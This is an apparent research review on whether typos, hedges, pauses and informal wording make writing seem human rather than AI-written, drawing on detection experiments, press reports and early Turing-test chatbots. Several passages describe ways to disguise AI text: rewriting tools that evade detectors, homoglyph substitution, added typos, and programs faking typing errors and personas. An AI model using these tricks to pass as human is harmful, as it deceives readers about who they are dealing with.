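Some readers seem to associate errors with human authors. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) gave 42 students in New Zealand 20 short answers to survey questions, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The students identified the author correctly 76% of the time. Afterwards, 22 of them mentioned spelling and grammar among their criteria, and they tended to attribute errors to people because they thought an AI would not make them. Most of the students were studying computer science, so they may have known more about chatbots than the average reader.

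In this experiment, however, the students could not have told human answers from AI ones by counting errors. The researchers had passed ChatGPT's answers through Undetectable.AI, a tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. The writing assistant Grammarly found no mistakes in ChatGPT's original answers, but 13 in the rewritten ones and 10 in the human ones. The students must have relied on something else, perhaps vocabulary or structure, each of which 32 students mentioned. They may also have noticed the kinds of errors. One human answer contained "telling met" for "telling me", plausibly a typing slip, while a rewritten one had "Therefore." as a whole sentence.

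Readers can also take smooth prose as a sign of a human author. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants read pairs of texts, one by a human and one by an AI. They tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one, although the human text was easier for them in only about 30% of the pairs. This tendency was stronger among participants who received no feedback on their answers. The tenant reasoned the opposite way, that an agent who writes too well is probably a chatbot.

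Readers' stated criteria do not always reflect how they decide. Velasquez and Teston (2026), in *It's Giving AI*, asked 76 readers to judge who or what had written academic abstracts, and argue that such judgements start from a "felt sense" that readers struggle to put into words. One participant found it "hard to say exactly what tipped me off". Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages* describes interviews with 25 people who had sorted emails by author. Some thought perfect grammar pointed to a machine and typos to a person, but their theories contradicted one another, and 12 of the 25 admitted at some point that they were relying mainly on instinct. Readers may therefore give typos little weight even when they say typos prove a human author, or be influenced by typos without mentioning them.

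### What experienced readers do with errors

Experience with chatbots changes how readers interpret grammar. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, compared four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, with five who often wrote or edited with them. In the first round, both groups read the same 60 magazine and newspaper-style articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The inexperienced readers identified 57% of the machine articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, so they were effectively guessing, though they were fairly confident, at 4 out of 5. The experienced readers identified 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Over five rounds and 300 articles, a majority vote among the five experienced readers got only one article wrong.

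The inexperienced readers believed that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, while the experienced ones knew that people make more grammatical errors. But that can't have been the main reason the experienced readers succeeded, because the human articles came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*, whose editors remove most errors. The experienced readers most often mentioned words that AI overuses, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", as clues, followed by formulaic sentences and structure, and a lack of originality.

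Adding a typo would leave those clues in place. An essay that calls a city "a vibrant testament to human ingenuity" sounds almost as much like a chatbot when "ingenuity" is misspelled. Russell and colleagues did not test typos, but they did test paraphrased articles and articles that a model was instructed to make sound more human. The readers' majority vote identified all of these correctly. Individual readers were less reliable. One of the five relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human author, and identified only 5 of 30 articles by the model o1-pro and none of the 30 that had been humanized. That reader had done well in the earlier rounds, so a rule of thumb that works on one model can fail on another.

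Five experienced readers are too few to show how common such skill is. Larger groups without special experience still do badly. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news texts, including output from six language models. Participants could not reliably tell machine-written from human-written text.

### How rarely readers suspect AI

These experiments asked people directly whether they were dealing with a machine, a question that may never occur to them in everyday life. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar had 647 Americans imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a friend's thank-you note, an application for a job as a nanny, a data analyst's cover letter, or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT had written all four, with minimal editing to make them similar in length. Zhu and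 Molnar told one group that Alex had written the email alone, a second that Alex had used a chatbot for all of it, and a third that either was possible. They told a fourth group nothing about how Alex had written it.

Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and trustworthiness. The researchers combined the ratings into a score that averaged about zero overall. Alex scored 0.39 when participants knew that Alex had done the writing and −0.94 when they knew that Alex had used a chatbot. Participants who were told nothing about this gave Alex 0.43, as if they had no doubt that Alex had written every word. Yet 46% of all participants said they had used a chatbot in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone else.

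Raising the possibility of AI made people only a little more suspicious. Participants who knew that either a person or a chatbot might have written the email gave Alex a score of 0.13. Zhu and Molnar treat this as an average of the scores for a known human writer (0.39) and a known chatbot user (−0.94), weighted by how likely each seemed. By that calculation, participants judged Alex as if there were about a 19% chance that a chatbot had written the email.

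Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the pair repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 people and less formal writing. Participants read a social media post about an internship, text messages apologizing for a cancelled dinner, or a dating profile. Again, those with no information about who wrote the text rated the sender as highly as those who knew that a human had written it. Molnar writes in The Conversation that even people who use AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default.

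A typo therefore does little to signal a human author in most everyday messages. The emails in the first experiment were clean ChatGPT prose, and readers who had not been prompted did not suspect a chatbot, so there was no suspicion for a misspelling to remove. The tenant who finds the agent's apostrophe reassuring is unusual in having wondered about chatbots at all.

When readers have doubts, a typo could help, but not by much. Suppose typos are ten times as common in human messages as in AI ones, and readers know this. A typo would then lower their suspicion that AI wrote the message from 19% to about 2%, and Alex's score would rise from 0.13 to about 0.36. A more convincing sign could add only another 0.03, because a known human scores 0.39. Any damage the typo did to Alex's image would reduce the typo's benefit.

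A typo helps a writer more when readers are more suspicious of AI use. Molnar told Dolan that university teachers' vigilance can turn into "full-on paranoia", and that he and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes, such as grades and hiring, make readers more suspicious. Their experiments so far were also limited to imaginary scenarios and participants living in the United States, and nobody had a live conversation with Alex. The AI messages were entirely machine-written, so the results may not apply to people who use a chatbot only to tidy a few sentences.

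### What an error costs the writer

Errors usually damage the writer's image. Bluvstein and colleagues review earlier studies in which readers of emails and essays rated people who made spelling and grammatical errors lower on competence, trustworthiness and mental ability. Boland and Queen's study of would-be housemates, described earlier, found a similar penalty. Witchel and colleagues found that the penalty for spelling errors in short online texts grows with the number of errors. Hindi mentions Nicole Ellison's research on online dating, which also suggests that errors count against the writer.

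The size of the penalty varies a good deal. Lebrun and colleagues asked the New Zealand students to rate the quality of each survey answer before the students knew that AI had written any of them. In six of the ten pairs, the human and AI answers rated about equally. The students preferred the AI answer in three pairs, where the human answer was informal and had noticeable typos and incomplete sentences. The typos may explain only part of that preference, since the other faults could also have put the students off. In the tenth pair, the students preferred the human answer because the AI one was full of meaningless jargon.

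A few misspellings may do little harm to a chatbot that does its job. In the e-bike experiment, Laura's service was rated 5.41 without typos and 5.02 with them, and the plain version's service was rated 4.25 without typos and 4.04 with them. Bührke and colleagues could not rule out chance in either case. But the participants weren't actually renting bikes, and paying customers might have rated the service differently. Typos probably do more harm when readers have to trust the writer's knowledge, as in the earlier example of the online pharmacy.

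Correcting a typo in chat can lead people to expect more help from an agent than if the agent had made no typo. In the screenshot experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues, participants rated the help they expected at 5.12 for the agent who corrected "esle" and 4.02 for the one who made no typo. The gain was smaller in the experiment with the line-by-line greeting (4.59 against 4.10), and in the first live chat the difference could have been due to chance. Participants seem to have expected more help because the agent seemed more human. The researchers point out that everyone hits the wrong key sometimes, and that their results may not hold for grammatical errors, frequent errors or wrong information.

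The apostrophe in the agent's email is an uncorrected grammatical error. To test whether it does more good than harm, an experiment would need to show people the email with and without the error, tell only some of them that a chatbot might have written it, and ask both who wrote it and how far they trust the agent. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied uncorrected typos in finished text while readers suspected AI. Most studies of the penalty have left AI out, and the studies of AI authorship described here did not vary typos while keeping the rest of a text the same.

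## Experiments on readers: hedging, hesitation and informal style

Unlike a typo, a hedge changes the meaning of a message. If a letting agent writes "Dave should be there Thursday" instead of "Dave will be there Thursday", the tenant may think the agent more honest but less organized, and may decide not to stay home for Dave. The tenant's opinion of the agent and the decision about staying home are separate outcomes. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. A reader can also trust or rely on a message without believing that a person wrote it.

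### Three uses of a hedge

Some hedges report real uncertainty, as in "It's probably the valve, but Dave hasn't looked yet". Others are polite, as when an agent who knows the tenant turned off the boiler writes "You may have turned it off". Some only fill space, as in "I just sort of wanted to maybe check in". Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that the way people express uncertainty depends on social hierarchy and speaking habits as well as what they know.

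Each use could affect credibility differently. Admitting doubt about the valve may make the agent seem less expert but more honest. The polite hedge may seem kind, but a tenant who takes it literally will think the cause is still unknown. The fillers add no information and may make the agent sound unsure of everything. Readers can't always tell the uses apart, since "I think it's the valve" could be any of the three.

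*How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing* distinguishes lexical hedges, which are single words or phrases such as "might", from discourse-based hedges, which are whole sentences about the limits of a finding.

### When people hedge

The best-known evidence that hedging can help comes from science news. Jensen (2007), in *Simplifying Science*, gave 910 undergraduates news articles about cancer research. The articles contained no, low or high uncertainty, expressed either by the scientists who had done the research or by outsiders. Students trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when the article contained more uncertainty and the scientists who had done the research expressed it. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Jensen's 2008 article on the subject found that hedging did not change how much expertise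 readers thought the scientists or journalists had, so the gain was in apparent honesty.

Later results were weaker. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes a replication with people recruited in shopping malls, in which hedging by scientists made the journalists seem more credible but not the scientists. In the experiment in Zhang's dissertation, *Conflicting health-related scientific evidence in news reports*, hedging made no difference to the credibility of either scientists or journalists.

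Hedges can also count as "powerless" language, which sounds weaker than a plain assertion. Gretton and Mastroianni summarize a 2008 experiment by Durik and colleagues in which colloquial hedges such as "sort of" gave readers a worse impression of the writer than using no hedges. Professional hedges such as "may" did not have this effect. The effect of colloquial hedges appeared only among readers who scored lower on scientific reasoning. This is a problem for writers who add hedges to sound human, because "sort of" sounds more natural than "may" in a casual message.

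Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that, in three experiments on consumer recommendations, experts were more persuasive when they sounded unsure and non-experts when they sounded sure. They suggested that the mismatch surprises people and makes them pay attention, which increases persuasion if the arguments are good. Earlier studies had found that certainty made speakers more persuasive, but Tormala told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2010) that those studies concerned matters with a correct answer, such as court testimony, and that matters of taste might work differently.

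The finding has not held up well. When other researchers repeated the pair's restaurant experiment with 1,018 people, experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For non-experts, any benefit of certainty was too small to distinguish from chance.

Hedging seems safest when writers name a specific gap in their knowledge and still stand by the main claim. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a scientist who lost trust after calling an estimate of how many people get long COVID "of limited significance", which may have sounded like a retraction. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that sources seem less credible when experts contradict one another than when they agree that the answer is uncertain.

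A hedge may also help later, if the claim turns out to be wrong. In a trial by Batteux and colleagues that Gretton and Mastroianni review, people read that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had said. They lost less trust in the representative if the original message had admitted uncertainty. Similarly, an agent who wrote that Dave "should" come on Thursday has less to explain if he comes on Friday. But this benefit depends on real doubt about Thursday. An agent who hedges only to sound human may leave the tenant unsure about an appointment that was certain.

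### When an AI system hedges

Early chatbot researchers worried that chatbots hedged too little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, and warned that people would rely on wrong answers as a result.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested what happens when an AI system hedges. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, they began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth saw no AI answers.

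| Outcome | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| How humanlike the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
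| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

Participants who saw first-person hedges agreed with the system less often, had less confidence in its answers and were less keen to use it than the group without hedges, but they did not rate it as less trustworthy. One complained that it was "very non-committal". With impersonal hedges, the differences were mostly in the same direction, but none was statistically significant.

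Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so participants could not have used them to identify the wrong answers. The hedges probably helped by making people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. Suspicion was also unusually useful here because half the answers were wrong. The group without any AI answers was the most accurate, at 74.2% correct.

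Kim and colleagues had thought that expressing doubt, especially in the first person, might make the system seem more human, but it did not. However, participants knew the answers came from an AI system, so the experiment measured how humanlike a known machine seemed. Hedging might still affect readers who are unsure whether a person wrote the text.

UC Irvine (2025) reports that adding uncertain phrasing to a model's answers helped users judge the accuracy of those answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty and found that some backfired. When the display showed uncertainty for individual tokens, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors. When it showed uncertainty for each relation an answer asserted, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, seemingly because they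 treated the display as a substitute for checking. These results may not carry over to ordinary prose, because a hedge inside a sentence is less conspicuous than such a display.

### Hesitation on the screen

A chatbot can also seem to hesitate by pausing, typing slowly or rewriting its words while the reader watches. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, built three chatbots on the same language model. One replied normally, the second paused as it typed, and the third paused and edited its text. Participants discussed hobbies with each chatbot, in random order, without knowing whether they were talking to a person.

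The chatbot that paused and edited averaged 2.9 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.5 for the normal chatbot and 1.7 for the one that only paused. Six participants liked the self-editing chatbot best, three the normal one and two the one that only paused. These results come from 11 people, because Zhou and Hu excluded nine of their 20 recruits, mostly for incomplete data. None of the differences was statistically significant.

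The design also makes the result hard to interpret. The model often lost track of the conversation, and participants complained that the pausing chatbot repeated what they had said, a problem unrelated to the pauses. The self-editing program chose words at random to delete or replace with synonyms, so some edits looked odd. One participant felt the self-editing chatbot was imitating a human and found this "creepy". The paper's abstract mentions improved trustworthiness, but none of the rating questions it lists is about trust. At most, the scores fit the earlier finding that corrected typos make a chat agent seem more human.

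A much larger experiment varied only the speed and order in which text appeared. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, asked 297 people to imagine that they were writing with an AI tool, which then continued a prepared text. The continuation appeared at 160 words per minute (a little faster than human typing), 600 (a little faster than normal reading) or 6,000, or at 600 with the characters appearing in reverse or random order.

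Participants rated each tool from −2 to 2. The slow and medium tools seemed more human (0.75 and 0.78) than the fast one (0.53), and the reverse and random tools seemed least human (0.16 and 0.01). Trust did not differ reliably between the three tools that typed forwards (0.71 to 0.85), but it was lower for the other two. Slowing a chatbot down can therefore make it seem more human without making people trust it more.

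Participants also rated the writing itself slightly better when it appeared at medium speed than when it appeared slowly or fast, although the researchers had assigned texts to speeds at random. One participant said that slow text "gives you an illusion that the computer is using more power", and so seems more accurate.

These effects depend on watching the text appear, so someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email cannot pass on its pauses.

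### Informal wording and personal detail

Most evidence on informal style comes from people's reports of what seems human. In the rewriting exercise described earlier, Cheng and colleagues showed each of 700 chatbot replies to two people. At least one of the two saw signs of social skills in 42% of the replies, and signs of a sense of self in 38%. To make the replies less human, participants removed slang and smileys, and almost always removed "I". They also cut claims to have a past, such as "My team used to be".

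But they also removed formal courtesies, including "Thank you for your input" and offers to do one's best to help, which reminded them of customer service workers. A formal message can therefore seem human too, as a stiff, polite email from a letting agent does.

Readers rely on similar cues when they have to guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, participants tended to associate first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics with human authors. Language models produce all three easily, so these cues misled participants, just as informality misled one of the experienced readers described earlier.

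The evidence on lower-case openings and sentence fragments is weaker still. Personas for Turing tests often combine them with slang and personal detail, so it is hard to tell which feature persuades the judges. Informality may also put readers off, since the New Zealand students liked the informal survey answers less, though the typos in them may have been to blame.

Personal detail probably persuades readers more when they can check it. "I had the same boiler in my old flat" makes the agent sound human, but a chatbot can invent that. "Dave says you've still got his torch" is also informal, and the tenant can check whether they have the torch.

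### Whether readers hear a person or a chatbot

Hedging can suggest either a mind or a machine, depending on what is hedged. Participants in the rewriting exercise often deleted "maybe" from statements of fact, because doubt about a fact suggested a mind to them. They sometimes added hedges to opinions so that the system would not seem to hold a view of its own, since this caution suggested a machine trying to stay neutral.

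This may help explain why people complain both that chatbots hedge constantly and that they are overconfident. Ulmer and colleagues write that models often state their answers very confidently. A chatbot can do that and still add that circumstances vary and the reader should consult a professional. Such caveats would fit almost any answer, so the reader learns little from them about which part might be wrong.

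What seems human also changes as people get used to chatbots. One participant in the rewriting exercise marked "Great!" as human, but then added that it did not seem very human after all, because many AI systems open their replies that way. Cheng and colleagues, who ran the exercise in July 2024, call anthropomorphism "a moving target". Readers who have seen many chatbot caveats since then may take a general hedge as a sign of AI.

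A specific doubt should be a more reliable sign of a human author than a generic hedge. "Please note that repair times may vary" could come from any chatbot or company, and adding "perhaps" would not change that. "Dave reckons it's the valve, but he said that last time" would be harder for a chatbot to produce unprompted, because it would need to know what Dave said last time.

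## Evidence on writers: press reports and editing experiments

Since late 2025, journalists have interviewed several people who deliberately make their writing less polished so that it seems human. The interviews show what these people do and why. To find out whether it works, researchers need experiments in which writers change a text and someone else judges it.

### What people say they do

Veltman's *How to make emails sound human with the growing use of AI tools*, an NPR radio report from November 2025, describes how Peter Sleiman, the creative director of a video agency, sometimes makes small typos on purpose to seem human. He may also leave out a full stop, or type a smiley as a colon and a bracket instead of using an emoji. Luca Oake, an entrepreneur, dislikes typos because they make messages harder to read, but she writes "I" in lower case. Her software keeps correcting it, so the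 error now takes effort to make.

Others make chatbot-written text look less polished. Sean Chou, who has co-founded several tech companies, drafts LinkedIn posts with AI, then replaces the em dashes with pairs of short dashes, hoping they will look more handmade. He also tones down the model's bolder claims. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn’t Use AI*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* article, describes both Chou and an AI user named Marcy, who will leave in an accidental typo. Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, told the same reporter that more people now add typos or run-on sentences to AI prose. Daniel Zock, a graduate student in Veltman's report, tells ChatGPT to avoid dashes so that he doesn't have to edit them out.

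The weakest step in the argument that typos must stop working as a signal was that people who send AI text will bother to fake them. These cases show that some people do, but there are too few examples to tell whether enough people do it to make typos useless to readers.

The Atlantic's *The Typo Vibe Shift* (May 2026) reports that some job applicants add typos to their cover letters, while celebrities and chief executives win praise for sounding authentic in emails full of errors. The applicants are taking the bigger risk because, like the trainee at the law firm, they have less status.

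Nicole Ellison told *Time* that the meaning of typos had "come full circle", though she said only that a typo "maybe" signals care now. Her research on dating profiles supports only the older, negative meaning. She also said that there are "no established norms" yet for writing with AI and that she expects society to develop some, as Hindi reported in February 2026.

Hollandbeck, the magazine editor, objects that deliberate mistakes help criminals. He writes that online fraudsters have long put small mistakes in phishing emails to make them look authentic, so readers who trust typos are easier to deceive. He gives no figures, but fraudsters do have an incentive to do this. He also objects on principle to writers lowering their standards to show that they care about writing.

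### Fear of software and fear of readers

Some writers worry about AI detectors and others about human readers. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, attributes the trend to detectors, which can mistake even polished human writing for AI. In *Dine ’n em-dash*, a writer admits to replacing well-used em dashes with commas so that suspicious readers won't think a chatbot wrote the text. Veltman mentions tech workers who fear that recipients will treat their AI-assisted emails as spam, which could mean that a filter blocks the emails or that a person deletes them.

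The distinction matters because a change can work on a detector but not on a reader, or the reverse. Replacing the letter "a" with an identical-looking Cyrillic character can confuse a detector, but no reader will notice. A smiley made of punctuation may charm a reader without affecting the detector's score much. A student's work may go through a detector and then to a teacher. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, quotes university guidance that teachers should be wary of work that is "atypically correct in grammar, usage, and editing". A student who reads that has a reason to leave errors in, regardless of how they affect a detector's score.

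### What the press reports leave open

These reports don't show how common deliberate typos are. Journalists looked for people who had changed their writing, and Sleiman and Oake were at a technology conference, where people probably think about AI more than most people do. A better estimate would require asking a random sample of writers whether they had recently added an error, or left one in, to seem human. The survey would also need to ask whether a chatbot had written the text, because errors left by honest writers and by AI users have opposite effects on how well typos signal a human author.

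There is also less evidence than the number of articles suggests. *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They're Not AI* (Vermes) summarizes the article in *The Atlantic*. Hindi (2026) notes in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?* that Ellison's remark about care appeared in *Time* and then, almost word for word, in *The Atlantic*. A reader of all these pieces might think several experts had independently noticed the same change.

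The reports also don't show whether the typos work. Sleiman doesn't know what his recipients made of the word he misspelled. Judging by the experiments with Alex's emails, most of them probably never suspected a chatbot.

Counts of individual words give firmer evidence that writers avoid looking like AI, though they don't cover typos. Mezeklieva reviews research on "delve", a word that ChatGPT overused. Its frequency in major scholarly databases rose by more than 1,500% between 2022 and 2024. Soon after researchers publicly linked the word to ChatGPT in early 2024, it became less common in the abstracts of new scientific papers. The frequency of "significant", which ChatGPT also overused but which had attracted less attention, kept rising. This suggests that authors dropped "delve" because they knew it looked suspicious. However, newer models also use "delve" less, which may explain part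 of the fall.

### Writers who expect a detector

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (April 2026) tested whether the threat of detection changes how people write. Twenty-one people each wrote opinion pieces of 200 to 400 words for and against remote work, with a chatbot available on the same screen. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyze their text and that the researcher would record the score. The other nine saw no notice. The notice did not describe what AI writing looks like, and a bad score had no consequences.

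A separate group of 251 judges then compared pairs of texts arguing the same side, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer. The judges had to pick the text "written by a human" and did not know that both writers had been free to use a chatbot. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

The warned writers worked somewhat differently, but their texts were much the same:

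| Measure | Unwarned writers | Warned writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text | 9.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| Average chatbot exchanges per text | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Average length | 275 words | 278 words |
| Median overlap with a chatbot reply (1 is a full copy) | 0.978 | 0.953 |

Most writers in both groups pasted in a chatbot reply almost unchanged. The groups also used similar numbers of contractions, first-person pronouns and hedges, and varied their sentence lengths similarly. The experiment did not count spelling errors, so it can't show whether warned writers added typos. They may have asked the chatbot for a more casual tone, but the overlap score would still be close to 1 if they pasted the result.

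The clearest difference was that several warned writers gave up on the chatbot and no unwarned writer did. One of them never sent the chatbot a message, and judges picked this writer's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the warned group's share falls from 54.13% to 52.11%, so one person accounts for about half of the group's lead over chance. The judges may therefore have been recognizing human writing rather than well-disguised AI text.

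The paper reports that guessing would produce a result this lopsided only about once in 4,000 tries. That calculation wrongly treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent. Each judge made about eight of them, and each of the 41 texts appeared in almost 100. An unusually lively text would win many comparisons, and the calculation would count each win as new evidence about warnings.

A rough check is to count each text once. Judges picked 15 of the 23 warned texts more than half the time, but only 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about once in 36 tries. This still overstates the evidence, because nearly all the writers contributed two texts. The paper acknowledges the problem and plans a more cautious analysis, but argues that the result is consistent across both sides of the debate and across judges with different levels of confidence. However, those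 comparisons all involve the same 21 writers, so the warned group may simply have included a few people who write more distinctively.

The experiment also mixes the two fears described above, because the warning mentioned software but people did the judging. A writer who changed the text to beat a detector might have made changes that no judge would notice.

### Editing the same article five times

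In Mezeklieva's experiment, participants had to convince a person that a human had written the text. The experiment also imitated what happens when machines learn the tricks that writers use against them. It started with 21 news articles of about 200 words each, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Five people edited each article in turn to make it seem more human, each working from the previous person's version. All 105 participants were native English speakers.

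The instructions described a professor who would judge whether the text was human. Before editing, participants read two other articles in the style of the AI they had to differ from. The first person in each chain read ordinary GPT-5.2 articles. Each later person read articles to which GPT-5.2 had applied the previous person's tricks, using that person's edits and reasons for them. If the first editor replaced formal words with plain ones, the second would read AI articles that also used plain words, and would have to find another way to differ.

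Participants edited the article sentence by sentence, explained each change, and said whether their version seemed more human than the one they had received. A chain would have stopped early if two people in a row had answered no, but this never happened. Only five of the 105 answered no, and three of those had changed nothing. Three of the five were the last person in their chain, which may mean the task was getting harder.

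These answers show that the editors believed they had succeeded. But people who have just spent 20 minutes improving a text are likely to think it has improved, and Mezeklieva did not ask outside readers to compare the versions. The experiment is therefore evidence of what people try when they want to seem human, but not of whether it works.

Mezeklieva measured three features of the edited articles, including vocabulary variety and sentence complexity. The vocabulary score is the average number of words a text runs before repeated words bring the share of different words down to 72%. It started between roughly 115 and 290 and fell by about 10 points with each round of editing. Sentence complexity, measured by the distance between grammatically linked words, did not change.

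The third was the number of errors that the proofreading program LanguageTool found. Errors increased over the first two rounds to about 0.7 per 100 words, or one or two in a 200-word article, and then levelled off. After a correction for testing several outcomes at once, the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Most chains stayed close to zero, but one exceeded 3 errors per 100 words. After the first round, the most common errors involved punctuation and capital letters, and typos remained rare.

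Some errors were deliberate. One participant justified an edit by saying that "AI's don't make simple typos like this", and another called overly perfect punctuation a giveaway. But others explained their edits with "Spelling error" or "the spelling wasn't right", which suggests that they were correcting mistakes. Since the original articles contained almost no mistakes, these participants were probably removing ones that earlier editors had added, which may help explain why errors stopped increasing. People typing quickly into an online form also make mistakes by accident, so the small early rise may overstate how many people made errors deliberately.

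Most participants seem to have preferred plainer words. They often described replacing formal vocabulary, shortening sentences and cutting examples. Mezeklieva suggests that simplifying is the easiest option for someone working alone and in a hurry. Inventing slang might set human writers apart more clearly, but slang needs a group of people who share it. The setting also discouraged typos, because participants were writing a news article for a professor. They might have used many more in a text message.

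Plainer wording may also be a better choice than deliberate typos. Replacing "crucial" with "important" removes a clue that the experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues relied on, while adding a typo leaves that clue in place. Unlike a typo, plain wording doesn't make the writer look careless. But chatbots can copy it just as easily, and if everyone simplifies, human writing will become more uniform.

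The experiment can't show that competition with the AI caused the loss of variety. Five rounds of ordinary editing might also have made the articles plainer, and the experiment had no comparison group that edited without trying to seem human, or that competed against an AI that stayed the same. It is also unclear whether participants responded to the changing examples. The reasons they gave did not shift steadily from round to round, though in some exploratory analyses they seemed to move one way and then back. Many participants may have relied on what they already believed about AI writing, much as "delve" still looks suspicious although newer models use it less.

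### Accusations in book reviews

Book reviews are useful evidence of what makes readers suspect AI, because reviewers aren't asked to guess who wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (September 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. A language model scored how strongly each review suggested that AI had written the book. A person who separately scored 50 of the reviews agreed with the model on 49.

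The model flagged 38 reviews, or 4.4%. Thirteen of them were among the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, a rate of 35%. In the seven other categories, which included gardening and American history, the rate never exceeded 6%. Some books about AI may contain more AI text, but the subject also seems to make readers more likely to suspect it. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was in an AI-related category, compared with 4.4% when its subject was not technical.

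At least two accusations were false, because the books came out before ChatGPT existed. One reviewer wrote in 2024 that AI had generated most of a book published in 2018, and another wrote in 2025 that a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. These reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean "formulaic".

Two of the 38 flagged reviews turned out not to mention AI at all. The remaining 36 gave these main reasons:

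| Main reason for suspecting AI | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor grammar, coherence or editing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 |
| An author who may not exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| A change from the author's usual style | 1 |

Four reviewers thus treated bad writing as their main evidence of AI, whereas people who add typos hope that errors will make their writing seem human. That is a small number of reviewers, and the sample covers only critical reviews of bestsellers, so it can't show how most readers interpret errors. The paper suggests that some of the books may contain text from older or cheaper models, which make more mistakes. Readers may also expect more of a book than of an email. Publishers are supposed to correct books, so errors in one suggest that it was produced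 cheaply, perhaps with AI, while the letting agent's misplaced apostrophe suggests only that the agent was in a hurry.

Errors can also make readers suspect several things at once. One reviewer of a computer security guide concluded that it was AI slop, badly edited, or written by someone whose first language was not English. A non-native English writer who adds typos to seem human could instead confirm all three suspicions.

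## Tests of models that imitate human imperfection

The idea that a machine could pass as human by making mistakes predates any program that tried it. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so the interrogator could identify the machine by setting it arithmetic problems. Turing replied that a machine built for the game would get some of the sums wrong on purpose. But he warned that an "unsuitable decision as to what sort of a mistake to make" might expose a faulty machine.

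### Programs that made typing errors

*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, at which Shieber was a referee. Ten judges, none of them computer experts, had about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people. Half the judges classed the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, as human. It was programmed to make typing errors, and its transcripts contain "therfore" and "pre]fer".

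The errors probably weren't the main reason for its success. Each contestant had to choose a topic, and Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", so a judge could take nonsense for a joke. Shieber compares this with PARRY, an older program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists could not tell its transcripts from those of real patients, because they expected such patients to give evasive and disconnected answers. A later chatbot, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and first language excused its bad grammar and ignorance. It convinced a third of the judges at a 2014 contest that it was human.

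Three of the ten judges in Boston also took a human contestant, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. At least one thought no person could know so much about Shakespeare. Turing had similarly expected interrogators to recognize a machine by its overly accurate arithmetic.

Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, explains why he built typing errors into his entry for the 1996 contest. Judges could watch each message being typed, so a program needed a believable typing speed, pauses for thought and some mistakes. Hutchens complained that this broke Turing's rule that only the words should count. From transcripts of earlier contests, he concluded that the biggest giveaway was programs repeating themselves word for word. Clean spelling was a smaller problem, and the data from later Loebner contests, described above, gave no sign that typos helped the human contestants either.

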